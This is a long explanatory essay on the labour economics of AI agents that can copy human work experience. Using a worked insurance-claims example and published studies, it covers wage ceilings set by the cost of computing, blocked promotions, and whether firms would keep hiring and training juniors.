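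New workers started out solving about 1.8 problems an hour. They took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 without the assistant, and two months if they had it from the start. Some of this improvement was real learning. When the assistant broke down, workers who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before they ever used it, while those who had mostly ignored it did not.

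It is less certain that the gains came from the top performers' experience. The assistant also helped workers write more fluent English and find the right technical document, and both would help beginners most. The best evidence that it spread the top performers' methods is that weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between their messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this only suggestive, because a change in what customers asked about could also have affected the text.

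A randomized trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a similar pattern with smaller effects. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer service workers with less than a year in the job, about half of whom got an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Those with access identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter. Their ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, but just as many customers came back within three days with the same problem. The weaker workers improved most, while among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and more customers came back, possibly because using the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

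The assistants in this trial may have had less experience to pass on because so much of the job was already written down. Workers had standard procedures and a searchable library of replies. Chats averaged under eight minutes, compared with about 40 in the earlier study, and workers used the AI's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats.

In the work covered by both studies, beginners become competent within months, and the chat text contains almost everything that matters. A claims handler learns for much longer, and some of what she knows comes from phone calls, visits to damaged houses and cases that went wrong years later. A model trained on her letters would miss much of this unless the insurer had recorded it. So the studies show that software can speed up the early stage of learning in a job that leaves good records, but they provide little evidence about the later years.

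They also measure output rather than pay. Managers at the software company thought the assistant might have raised workers' bonuses, but said that firms commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. The best workers had supplied many of the examples that made the assistant useful, but it barely raised their own output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may need to pay workers for what they contribute to the assistant's training. Otherwise, top performers who rely on its suggestions will have little reason to work out new solutions that the next version could learn from.

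### Dividing the handler's premium

Nobody has measured how one person's premium divides into these parts, but an example with invented numbers shows why the division matters. Tenure accounted for 0.14 of the handler's 0.56 in the earnings equation, or a quarter. The table therefore divides a quarter of her $30,000 premium, or $7,500, between knowledge of the insurer and deferred pay. The other $22,500 goes to more general skills and to the match. Skill in her occupation gets the largest amount, in line with Kambourov and Manovskii's findings.

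| Part of the premium | Amount per year | Effect of a competent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Skill useful in many occupations | $6,000 | Erodes it as agents spread to those occupations |
| Skill in claims handling | $11,500 | Erodes it at every insurer that uses the agent |
| Knowledge of this insurer | $4,500 | Erodes it if the agent also learns on the job here |
| A good match | $5,000 | Leaves it alone while the job lasts |
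| Deferred pay | $3,000 | Removes the reason for it |

An agent that arrived fully trained in claims handling but learned nothing on the job would put $11,500 of the premium at risk. It wouldn't know, for example, who in underwriting approves exceptions late on a Friday. If the insurer's agents could also keep what they learned in its offices, the amount at risk would rise to $16,000. How much of this she lost would depend on the price of copied experience and on whether the insurer still needed her for claims the agent handled badly. Her pay could even rise if agents made her judgment on those claims more valuable.

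Losing the job would be worse than keeping it at lower pay. A layoff with no agents involved would cost her the match, the deferred pay and the value of knowing this insurer, a total of $12,500. She could still take her skill in claims handling, worth $11,500, to a competitor. If the competitor had the same agent, she could lose that $11,500 too and earn only $6,000 more than a beginner.

The beginner has no premium to lose yet, but she accepts $40,000 partly because she expects to earn $70,000 later. If agents eliminated the $16,000 that pays for claims skill and knowledge of the insurer, she could expect to earn only $54,000 after twenty years. She would have much less reason to accept a low wage while she learned.

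## What happens to wages once experience can be copied?

An insurer has little reason to pay a claims handler more for an hour's work than it would pay to have an agent produce the same result. So where agents can do a whole job as well as people, the cost of running them limits what people can earn from it. A person's years of experience don't raise that limit, because a developer pays to teach the agent once and each further copy needs only computing. How much the limit matters depends on the price of computing and how much of the job agents can do.

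### The wage ceiling

To recover $50 million of training costs in a year, a developer would have to add $25 to the price of each hour of work if 1,000 copies each worked 2,000 hours, but only 25 cents if 100,000 copies did. Nearly all of the remaining cost is the agent's rental cost, which is the cost of running it for as long as it takes to do an hour of human work.

A developer with no competitors could charge almost as much as insurers pay their staff. But if several developers sell equally experienced agents, each can undercut the others until the price barely covers the rental cost and a small share of the training cost. Jackson and Kanik (2026) model both cases in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*. A monopolist keeps the price of AI high, so fewer firms use it and the workers it competes with lose less pay.

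Suppose a junior settles one routine claim an hour for $30, and a senior settles two for $60. Each claim costs the insurer $30 either way. An agent that settles two claims an hour for $20 brings the cost down to $10. If the insurer can rent as many agents as it likes, the most it will pay a person is

ceiling = person's hourly output × (agent's hourly cost ÷ agent's hourly output).

| | Claims per hour | Pay now | Ceiling if the agent costs $20 | Ceiling if the agent costs $80 |
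|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 1 | $30 | $10 | $40 |
| Senior | 2 | $60 | $20 | $80 |

With the $20 agent, both would have to take a two-thirds pay cut to keep doing this work. The senior would still earn twice as much as the junior, but her experience premium would shrink from $30 an hour to $10.

Many people would leave before their pay fell that far. If other jobs pay $25 an hour, neither worker will settle claims for less. A minimum wage above $10 would also stop the insurer from hiring the junior at her ceiling. A low ceiling can therefore reduce the number of jobs while barely changing the pay of those who remain.

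The calculation also assumes that the agent's work is as good as a person's and needs no checking. If the senior had to spend six minutes checking each claim the agent settled, the checking would add $6 a claim at her present pay. The ceilings would rise to $16 and $32, and the insurer would still need some seniors for the checking.

### When computing is scarce

An agent that costs $80 an hour settles claims for $40 each, which is more than either person costs per claim. The insurer would therefore keep its staff, even though the agent had all of their experience. In this example, both ceilings start to bind when the agent's cost falls below $60 an hour.

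An agent might cost that much because it uses a lot of computing. One task can turn into dozens of model calls once agents search, use tools, check their work and start other agents, according to O'Reilly's *This Week in AI*. Competing uses also raise the cost. If a software company would pay $80 for an hour of a chip's time, the insurer has to match that. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) bases a theory of wages on this opportunity cost, the value of what the same computing could do elsewhere.

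According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. No human workforce can grow nearly that fast. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI already had enough computing to run tens of millions of "digital workers", although only on a narrow set of tasks.

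Demand is growing quickly too. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. An insurer that wants to rent agents has to compete with uses like these.

Even so, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. At the slowest rate, the $80 agent would cost $60 after about seven weeks and $20 in under eight months. Epoch AI's figures come from tests with fixed performance targets, and agents doing long jobs may use much more computing than the tests require. Still, scarce computing looks more likely to protect claims handlers for a few years than for a whole career, unless demand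 keeps growing faster than supply.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what would happen to wages if a large group of tasks became automatable before anyone had built the computing to do them. At first, people still do nearly all of this work, and computing earns as much as the labor it replaces. As firms add chips, wages fall until no people are left doing those tasks. More computing then raises wages again, because everyone now works on tasks that machines can't do, and cheap automated work makes those tasks more valuable. During the early stage, an insurer might save very little by using agents, while the owners of the chips profit greatly.

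### How pooled experience could lower the ceiling

So far we have assumed that the agent's skill stays fixed. If agents also learned from their work and shared what they learned, they might need less computing and make fewer mistakes per claim, which would keep lowering the ceiling on wages.

Manufacturers have long observed something similar. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20% each time a factory doubled the total number it had built. Economists call this pattern a learning curve. If E is accumulated experience and c₁ is the cost per unit when E equals 1, then

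c(E) = c₁ × E^(−b).

A 20% fall per doubling makes b about 0.32.

A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years accumulates 80,000 hours of experience. A thousand copies of an agent, each working 2,000 hours, accumulate 2 million hours in a year, or 25 human careers. If an agent with one career of experience settled claims for $30 each, as the senior does, 25 careers of experience would cut the cost to 25^(−0.32), or about 36%, of that. Each claim would cost about $10.70, close to the $10 in the first example.

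Progress would then slow unless the insurer added more copies. The next 20% saving would take another year of work by all thousand agents, and the one after that would take two years.

The result depends heavily on how much of the experience is new. If only one hour in five taught the agents anything, they would gain five careers' worth of learning and the cost would be about $18. If only one hour in 25 did, they would learn as much as one veteran, and pooling would give them no cost advantage. The comparison slightly overstates how much the veteran learned, because it counts every hour of her career as instructive when she has also seen many nearly identical leaks.

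A thousand agents working through the same year would probably see a lot of repetition. Their 25 careers' worth of claims would include only one winter. However many copies the insurer ran, they would need five years to learn that a repair fails after five years. In the small test by Lenton and colleagues, the gains from pooling also leveled off after two users.

Nobody has measured a learning curve for pooled agents doing a real job. The 20% figure comes from factories, where better tools and larger production runs also cut costs, so $10.60 is not a reliable forecast. But pooling would matter even if it cut the cost only to $18, because the ceilings would then be 40% below what the junior and the senior earn now.

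### When human wages rise instead

Few jobs consist entirely of work that agents can do. When a task still needs a person, cheaper agents can make that person's work more valuable.

Suppose a storm claim takes an hour of assessment, which costs $60, and an hour of roof inspection, which costs $40. Only 100 inspectors live in the area, and insurers are willing to pay $100 a claim for as many claims as those inspectors can handle. If agents cut the cost of assessment to $20, insurers can afford to pay $80 for the inspection. Competition for the 100 inspectors could then double their pay, even though they are no better at inspecting roofs. The gain would shrink if former assessors retrained as inspectors, or if drones could do the inspections.

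Lower costs can also create new demand. An insurer that paid $200 claims without investigating them, because an assessment cost $60, might assess many more of them at $20 each. But if agents can do the extra assessments at the same price, the new demand helps human workers only when it also creates work that agents can't do, such as roof inspections, or when it uses up the available computing and raises the cost of agents.

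Some customers may prefer to deal with a person. If they would pay an extra $5 a claim to do so, the ceilings with the $20 agent would rise from $10 to $15 for the junior and from $20 to $30 for the senior. Korinek and Suh call jobs "nostalgic" if society reserves them for people even when machines could do them, and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing. They warn that the preference might not last. For instance, if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it could become hard to justify leaving verdicts to people.

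Restrepo is more skeptical. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from the best available medical AI because it lacked a human touch. He argues that enough computing could make up for almost any such lack, so the preference for human workers raises the limit on wages but doesn't remove it. His argument seems stronger for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, than for a wedding or a funeral, where a person's presence may be part of what the family is paying for.

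In Jackson and Kanik's model, wages diverge as AI improves. Pay falls for workers whose tasks AI can also do. It rises faster than total output for workers with the skills needed to build AI, and in line with output for everyone else, including doctors and teachers.

The reason is that AI itself takes labor to produce. Let A be the productivity of the AI industry and a the share of its costs that goes to replaceable workers, such as coders who help to train AI systems. Competition makes the price of AI equal to its cost of production, and replaceable workers can earn no more than that price. While firms are still moving from people to AI, these two conditions give

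builders' wage ÷ replaceable workers' wage = (ΦA)^(1/(1−a)),

where Φ is a constant that depends only on a. If a is one half, doubling the industry's productivity makes the ratio four times as large. The number of workers of each kind does not appear in the formula. Training more AI engineers would therefore not narrow the gap during this period, because the extra engineers would produce more AI, which would displace more of the other workers.

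*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) has a more hopeful result for the average worker: in its model, better AI raises wages unless AI replaces labor much more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates mostly describe machines that could not acquire a worker's experience. The model also treats labor as a single input, so it cannot show whether claims handlers' pay would fall while average wages rose.

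### What happens across the whole economy?

A worker whose pay has reached the ceiling can look for another job, but agents may be learning that job too. Korinek and Suh therefore divide all human work into small tasks and rank them by complexity. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any one holds back output.

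If K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labor and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do (a different Φ from the one in the wage formula above), labor earns more than capital as long as

Φ < (K/L) ÷ (1 + K/L).

This limit is 50% when capital and labor are equal, and about 91% when there is ten times as much capital as labor. Beyond the limit, too few human-only tasks remain to occupy everyone. Some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and competition brings everyone's pay down to the cost of using a machine. In one example with ten times as much capital as labor, wages rise steeply until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%.

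Investment raises the limit by adding capital, so wages depend on a race between investment and automation. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages keep growing if firms automate less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. They grow fastest at 9%, and above 18% they eventually collapse. The simulations give a sense of the timing:

- If firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace.
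- If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes only five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves many harder tasks untouched, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year.

In these simulations, the wage falls 64%, from about 1.40 in the model's units to 0.50. Even a temporary collapse would do lasting damage to someone who was 22 or 55 when it began. The model does not include experience, but copyable experience would probably make automation faster and more sudden, because once one agent had learned a task, every firm with enough computing power could automate it.

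Restrepo studies where an economy ends up if AI can do all work given enough computing, and computing keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy or logistics. Other work is supplementary, perhaps including hospitality and the arts. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, and at that point the wage for a skill is

wage = value of a unit of computing × computing needed to replace the person.

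Supplementary work that people still do alone pays less than this, because otherwise firms would automate it.

The ceiling from the insurance example still applies, but each worker can now move to whichever of her tasks would take an agent the most computing to do. Suppose the claims handler can also settle disputes between neighbors over a shared pipe, and an agent that did this equally well would cost $45 an hour. If there were enough demand for that work, she could earn up to $45 an hour, even if routine claims paid only $20.

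Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone with no AI and produced what they did before AI. Competitive markets already put everyone where they add most to output, so these workers must be earning at least as much outside the zone. Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no computing at all, so this result is consistent with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations. In their model, wages fall to what people would earn without any machines, and the fall is large because machines had raised wages so far beforehand.

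The guarantee would therefore offer little protection to a handler whose $60 an hour already depends on computers and other equipment. It also covers only workers as a whole, so some could lose while others gained. As Restrepo acknowledges, it can fail if people and AI compete for other scarce resources, such as land or energy. Korinek and Suh find that if a tenth of income goes to the owners of a resource in fixed supply, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow.

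The path to Restrepo's end state depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for AI to master a task, pay for a skill can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that required it. Copyable experience seems more likely to produce sudden drops, at least where computing is already plentiful.

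### Why teams of people might hold out longer

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) adds teamwork, which the other two models leave out. Its example has six coders, who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. Firms need both skills, and weakness in either one holds a whole team back. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, which is 1.8 for coders alone and 5 for an equal mix. When the writers arrive, coders' pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13, although their coding has not improved. Two coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but help others work together, then earn 2.41.

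Next, an AI arrives that matches the average person and costs 1 per copy. Everyone keeps their job, but the extra output lowers prices, so specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. Specialists still earn nearly three times the cost of a copy, because copies of one model all have the same weaknesses, while people with different skills can make up for each other's. If the AI then becomes better than every person at both tasks but no better at coordinating, specialists earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48.

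A firm that uses both people and agents will pay a worker at most the rental cost of an agent, plus the value of what she does better, minus what the firm loses on what she does worse. Suppose an agent costs $20 an hour. If the handler is worth $25 an hour more than the agent at getting colleagues to work together, and her slower paperwork costs the firm $10 an hour, the firm would pay her up to $35 an hour.

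| Model | What holds AI back | When human pay falls | What keeps it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Complex tasks and limited capital | Automation outruns investment | Enough tasks that only people can do |
| Restrepo | Limited computing and tasks AI hasn't mastered | AI masters the last task that needs a skill | The cost of the computing that would replace a person |
| Imas and colleagues | Poor coordination between agents | AI output lowers prices, or AI-only firms undercut human ones | Skills that agents lack, especially coordination |

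Agents still coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that a team's output grows with its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At those rates, 1,000 agents working on one project would produce only about 28 to 110 times as much as one agent, although this leaves out the value of finishing sooner. Poor coordination protects workers much less when the work is routine claims, because 1,000 agents can settle 1,000 separate claims without coordinating.

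Better coordination by AI could also eliminate jobs with little warning. Imas and colleagues consider a version of the example in which people can earn as much elsewhere as an AI copy costs. When AI gets better at coding and writing, firms that employ both people and AI replace their specialists gradually. When it gets better at coordinating, employment figures show no losses until firms using only AI become cheaper than firms using only people, at which point all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

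## What happens to young workers when seniors stay longer or entry slows?

Economists have found that when older employees postpone retirement by a few years at a firm that isn't growing, their colleagues get fewer promotions and smaller raises. The biggest losses usually fall on people close to promotion rather than on beginners. Across whole economies, higher employment among older people has not generally meant fewer jobs for the young. Young workers might fear a more severe version of this problem from AI agents, which need never retire and so could hold senior posts forever, blocking everyone below.

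### How one retirement moves several people

Suppose a senior claims handler at the insurer retires. The insurer promotes a junior to her post and hires a beginner to replace the junior. If the senior stays two more years instead, the junior waits two more years for the promotion, and the beginner waits just as long for a first job there.

Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues (2021), in *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets*, put this into a formula. In their model, a junior who is good enough for a senior post gets one with probability

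p = (g + d₂) ÷ ((1 − d₁) × λ × s), up to a maximum of 1.

In this formula, g is the growth in the number of senior posts, d₂ is the share of seniors who leave, d₁ is the share of juniors who leave, and λ is the share of juniors able to do senior work. The span, s, is the number of juniors per senior. The top of the fraction is the number of openings per senior post, and the bottom is the number of candidates per senior post.

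Suppose that over ten years half of the fifty juniors leave and 40% of the rest prove good enough to promote, which leaves ten candidates. If four seniors retire and the insurer doesn't grow, four of the ten get promoted. If one of those seniors stays on, only three do. If all four retire and the insurer adds seven senior posts, it has eleven openings, so all ten candidates can still be promoted even if one senior postpones retirement.

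Economists had mostly ignored such effects because they assumed that a firm could create another senior post for a good candidate, and that she could leave if it didn't. But the insurer may have no use for an eleventh senior, and a junior who moves to a rival may have to start in a lower position.

### Italy's sudden pension reform

In December 2011, during a debt crisis, the Italian government raised the age and years of contributions required for a public pension. The rules took effect within a month, so firms had no time to prepare. The rules also treated similar people very differently. A man born in 1951 who had worked without a break since he was 23 could retire in 2011, but a man born in 1952 with the same record had to wait four years and seven months longer than he had expected.

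Bianchi and colleagues used these differences to compare about 104,000 firms with 10 to 200 employees. For each firm, they calculated how long the reform had delayed the retirement of staff who were within three years of leaving, and followed the pay of everyone else. An average delay of about a year reduced other workers' raises by 2.5%, or €62 off a typical annual raise of €2,454. A smaller raise also lowers pay in later years, so the loss added up to as much as €718 per person over four years.

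The average conceals large differences between firms and between age groups:

| Coworkers | Cut in annual raise from about a year's delay |
|---|---|
| All | 2.5% |
| In shrinking firms | 8% |
| In the fastest-growing third of firms | About zero |
| Aged 35 or younger | No clear effect |
| Aged 36 to 55 | 3.8% |
| Over 55 | 10.3% |

Older coworkers probably lost the most because firms promote partly by seniority, which put them next in line for promotion. At the insurer, a 56-year-old handler waiting for a supervisor's post would lose more than a 23-year-old recruit.

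The delays also reduced promotions. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Wage and Promotion Impacts of Older Workers Delaying Retirement* (2021), a one-year delay among white-collar staff cut promotions into white-collar jobs by about 21%. A one-year delay among managers cut promotions into management by nearly half, although such promotions were already rare. Delays among blue-collar workers had no effect on promotions into white-collar jobs. These differences suggest that people were waiting for particular posts. If firms had held back promotions only because the reform raised their wage bills, it wouldn't have mattered which workers retired late.

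Beginners were also harmed to some extent. Firms with an extra year of delay laid off about 10% more people and hired 1.8% fewer. The figures on raises exclude people who were never hired, and so understate the harm to young workers.

### Did Italian firms hire fewer young people?

Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen (2016), in *A clash of generations?*, estimated the reform's effect on people under 30, using data on about 80,000 private firms with more than 15 employees. Firms hired about one fewer young person for every five workers the reform kept from retiring for a year. By this estimate, the reform accounted for 36,000 of the 150,000 youth jobs that disappeared.

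One problem with this comparison is that firms with many older staff were often already struggling. Italian law made dismissals difficult, so a firm that needed to shrink would stop hiring, and its workforce would age. Such a firm would have hired few young people even without the reform. Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen (2021) tried to remove this bias in the published version, *In medio stat victus*, by predicting each firm's share of older workers from earlier death rates among people aged 55 to 64 in the same region and industry. Those death rates should have no direct effect on later hiring.

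With this correction, for each worker kept from retiring, the firm had about 0.2 fewer young workers, much as before, and 0.7 to 0.8 fewer workers between 30 and 55. The loss of middle-aged workers is less certain, because the 2017 version of the paper had found no significant effect on them. It is also strangely large. Some of the affected older workers left by other routes, so firms ended up with only 0.2 to 0.3 extra older workers for each one the reform kept from retiring. Firms therefore lost three to five younger workers for every extra older worker they kept, which is too many to explain only by older workers occupying posts. The cost of unexpected wages during a recession might explain some of the loss, and the correction may also have missed part of the firms' earlier decline.

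Carta, D'Amuri and von Wachter studied the same reform and found the opposite. In their summary for VoxEU, an economics website, a 10% increase in a firm's older workers led to 1.8% more young workers and 1.3% more middle-aged ones, with no significant change in wages. They focused on larger firms, which can usually borrow and expand more easily, although they report similar results for a broader sample. Researchers therefore disagree more about whether the reform reduced youth employment than about whether it delayed promotions.

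Evidence from other countries is closer to the pessimistic results. In *Crowded Career Ladders?*, Badalyan studied a German reform that raised women's early retirement age by at least three years. Firms kept more older women, promoted fewer of their younger colleagues and hired fewer people from outside. Middle-aged workers just below the older women on the career ladder lost the most. *The Age Divide in the American Workplace* (Bianchi and Paradisi, 2026) cites a study of the Netherlands by Ferrari, Kabátek and Morris, which found that other employees' losses in hours and earnings almost entirely offset the extra hours older people worked.

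### Slower retirement in the United States

American firms can dismiss people much more easily than Italian ones, so a comparison with the United States helps to show whether strict employment law causes the problem. *The Impact of the Retirement Slowdown on the US Youth Labor Market* (Mohnen, 2025) compares commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, between 1980 and 2017. It uses differences in the ages of older workers to separate the effect of retirement from the effect of local economic conditions. If two areas have equally many workers over 55, but most are 57 in one and 64 in the other, the second will have more retirements over the next few years because of when people were born.

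Where fewer people retired, young people were about as likely to have a job as elsewhere, but fewer of them did high-skill work and more did low-skill work. Their wages fell, and they changed jobs less often.

This fits a long decline in young Americans' position at work. Bianchi and Paradisi calculate that full-time workers over 50 earned about 35% more per week than those under 30 in the late 1970s, and 47% more in 2024. Well-paid management jobs grew from just over 5% to just over 7% of full-time private-sector jobs, but older workers' advantage in getting them also grew.

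Delayed retirement probably explains only part of why older workers have pulled ahead. Bianchi and Paradisi cite research by David Deming showing that jobs requiring judgment and decision-making grew from 6% of employment in 1960 to more than a third in 2018. Experience is worth more in such jobs, so older workers might have gained an advantage even if everyone had retired on time. If AI agents can copy experience, that advantage could weaken, because agents would have to learn the same judgment that older workers have built up.

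### The lump-of-labor fallacy

Older people who keep working don't necessarily take jobs from younger people. Economists call the belief that they always do the lump-of-labor fallacy, because it treats the amount of work in an economy as fixed. Older people who stay in work spend their wages, which creates work for others. If more people want jobs, wages can adjust until firms find it worth hiring them. Later retirement also reduces the payroll taxes needed to fund pensions, which makes everyone cheaper to employ.

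Some governments have paid older people to retire early, which tests whether their leaving opens jobs for young people. In 1979, Denmark lowered the retirement age for the long-term unemployed from 64 to 60, partly to help young people get hired. The share of men aged 60 to 64 who were working or looking for work soon fell from 80% to 60%. The share among men aged 20 to 24 did not change for ten years. Germany made early retirement easier in 1972. Employment among people aged 55 to 64 fell by seven percentage points in four years, but youth employment did not rise.

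The Danish study belongs to a twelve-country project introduced in Gruber, Milligan and Wise's *Introduction and Summary* (2010). Over more than twenty years of data, the project found no sign that employing more older people left fewer jobs for the young. If anything, employment in both age groups rose and fell together. NBER's *Social Security, Retirement, and Youth Employment* (2009) reports that paying older people to leave work lowered youth employment. For the United States, Munnell and Wu's *Will Delayed Retirement by the Baby Boomers Lead to Higher Unemployment Among Younger Workers?* found no consistent harm to younger people's jobs or wages, even during the Great Recession that began in 2007.

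Boeri and colleagues point out that comparisons of national figures can hide displacement. A boom creates jobs for people of every age, so employment of the old and the young can rise together even if each older worker displaces somebody. Munnell and Wu tried to allow for this by using death rates among older men, and still found no consistent harm. The evidence against a fixed number of jobs is therefore fairly strong, but it mostly concerns whether young people have jobs at all. Bianchi and colleagues and Mohnen found clearer losses in promotions, pay and job quality.

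### Why firms and economies give different answers

A model in *Closing the Retirement Door and the Lump of Labor* (Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen, 2017) helps explain how a single firm can behave so differently from a whole economy. A senior who stays can make juniors more productive, for instance by checking their work. But she also adds labor to a firm whose offices, equipment and customers have not increased, so an extra junior is worth less to it.

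Suppose output is A × N^α, where N is the combined labor of juniors and seniors, A is a constant, and a 1% increase in labor raises output by α%. If wages can't change in the short run, the firm wants fewer young workers when

σ > 1 ÷ (1 − α).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily juniors and seniors can replace each other. If σ is 3, a 1% rise in seniors' pay relative to juniors' leads the firm to use 3% more juniors per senior. When α is 0.7, a senior who stays increases the demand for juniors if σ is below about 3.3 and reduces it if σ is higher.

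Over a longer period, the firm can rent more offices, buy more equipment and find more customers. If doubling everything doubles output, α is effectively 1 and the threshold becomes infinite. In the model, seniors who stay would then no longer reduce demand for young workers, however similar the two groups' work is.

Juniors at the insurer could therefore suffer for several years after a wave of postponed retirements, even if other firms eventually created enough jobs for everyone. But in Mohnen's results, which cover nearly four decades, young people remained as likely to have a job but lost some of the good ones. Economic growth seems to protect the number of jobs for young people better than the quality of those jobs.

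### What a bad start costs

A delay of a few years would matter more if young people were slow to catch up, and research on people who graduated in recessions suggests that many are.

Kahn (2010), in *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, followed white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. Because people might stay in college to avoid a recession or move to a state with more jobs, Kahn also predicted the unemployment rate each man would face from his year of birth and the state where he had lived when young. According to The American Prospect, starting wages were 6% to 7% lower for each percentage point of extra unemployment. If unemployment were three points higher, the beginner who would have earned $40,000 at the insurer might start on about $32,000. Kahn found that large losses lasted throughout the two decades studied. Men who graduated when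 unemployment was high worked about as much as luckier graduates, but in lower-level occupations.

Losses were smaller and shorter in Canada. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) used a much larger set of records linking graduates to their universities and employers. It found that graduating in a recession reduced annual earnings by about 9% at first, and that the loss took about ten years to disappear. The beginner on $40,000 would lose $3,600 in the first year. If that loss shrank by $360 every year and her normal salary never rose, she would lose about $20,000 in all.

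The Canadian graduates began at lower-paying firms and recovered partly by moving to better ones. Timing matters because people get about 70% of their total wage growth in their first ten years of work, according to NBER's *The Career Effects Of Graduating In A Recession*. Moving also gets harder with age, so graduates with the lowest expected pay may get stuck at worse firms and never fully recover, as Sablik explains in *Are New Graduates Left Behind in a Recession?* Schwandt and von Wachter also found lasting losses in the United States, especially among less advantaged entrants. Government support made up only part of these losses.

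These estimates might understate the harm if agents took over entry-level work, because most firms start hiring again after a recession. If every insurer could rent the same experienced agent, a young claims handler who had started at a poor employer would have fewer good ones to move to. The estimates might also overstate the harm, because a recession reduces hiring in most industries at once, while agents could leave plenty of jobs open in some industries. Employment data since 2022 can help show whether AI has already reduced entry-level hiring.

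### How agents differ from seniors who stay

A senior who postpones retirement keeps one post for a few more years. If she were an agent, the insurer could run copies of her in every senior post and all fifty junior posts. The pension studies examine much smaller changes. Two-thirds of the Italian firms that Bianchi and colleagues studied had nobody close to retirement, and the older workers who had to stay longer eventually left.

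Copying also makes business growth less reliable as a way to help juniors. In the promotion formula, new posts help them only if people fill those posts. If the insurer doubled its business by running more agents, g could stay at zero, and the agents wouldn't retire and create openings. Juniors would need growth that creates work agents can't do, such as the roof inspections in the earlier example.

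An agent also doesn't spend a salary. A handler who stays at work on $70,000 a year keeps paying for restaurant meals, house repairs and childcare, which helps create jobs for other people. If the insurer replaced her with an agent that cost $40,000 a year to run, that money would go to the agent's developer and to the companies that supply its chips and electricity. The $30,000 saved would go to the insurer's owners or, through lower premiums, to its customers. Total spending need not fall, so it would still be a mistake to assume a fixed amount of work. But if the money went mostly into more chips, less of it might reach people looking for a first job. The twelve-country evidence can't show how much this would matter, because all the workers in it earned and spent wages.

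An agent would be less of an obstacle to juniors than a person in one way, because it would be easier to remove. Italian courts could make firms with more than 15 employees take back workers they had dismissed unfairly, and the courts were especially protective of older workers. The insurer could switch off an agent whenever a person would do the work better or more cheaply. This would help juniors only if enough of them had learned the job to take over, which depends on whether firms would still hire and train them.

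## Would firms still hire and train juniors?

An insurer has two reasons to hire a junior claims handler. She can settle simple claims now, and she may later become a senior who can settle difficult ones. Agents that settled simple claims more cheaply would remove the first reason. The second would remain as long as the insurer needed people in senior posts, but agents that can copy their experience could weaken it too.

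### How many juniors does a firm need?

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model these two uses of a junior together. Firms have a fixed number of tasks, and a senior completes more of them than a junior. In each period, a share d_h of seniors and a share d_l of juniors leave. A junior who has work to do also has a chance q of learning enough to become a senior. The number of seniors stays constant when promotions exactly replace the seniors who leave:

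q × (1 − d_l) × number of juniors = d_h × number of seniors.

The span, or number of juniors per senior, is therefore

S = d_h ÷ [q × (1 − d_l)].

Suppose that each year 16% of the insurer's seniors and 20% of its juniors leave, and a junior has a 10% chance of learning the senior job. The span is then 0.16 ÷ 0.08, or 2. If the insurer has 25 seniors and 50 juniors, it loses four seniors a year. Five juniors learn the senior job, one of them leaves, and the insurer promotes the other four.

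The formula does not include productivity. In the earlier wage example, a junior settled one claim an hour and a senior settled two, so these 75 people settle 100 claims an hour. If AI made everyone 25% faster, the insurer would eventually need only 20 seniors and 40 juniors. But 16% of the seniors would leave every year, as before, so the insurer would still need two juniors for each senior. Even if a tool helped only seniors, some juniors would lose their jobs, because a firm with fewer seniors has fewer to replace.

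Faster learning does change the span. If AI doubled q, a junior's chance of qualifying in a given year, to 0.2, the insurer could maintain its senior staff with one junior per senior and would end up with about 33 of each. Friebel and colleagues call a firm with more juniors than seniors a pyramid and one with fewer a diamond. In their model, only faster learning can permanently turn a pyramid into a diamond.

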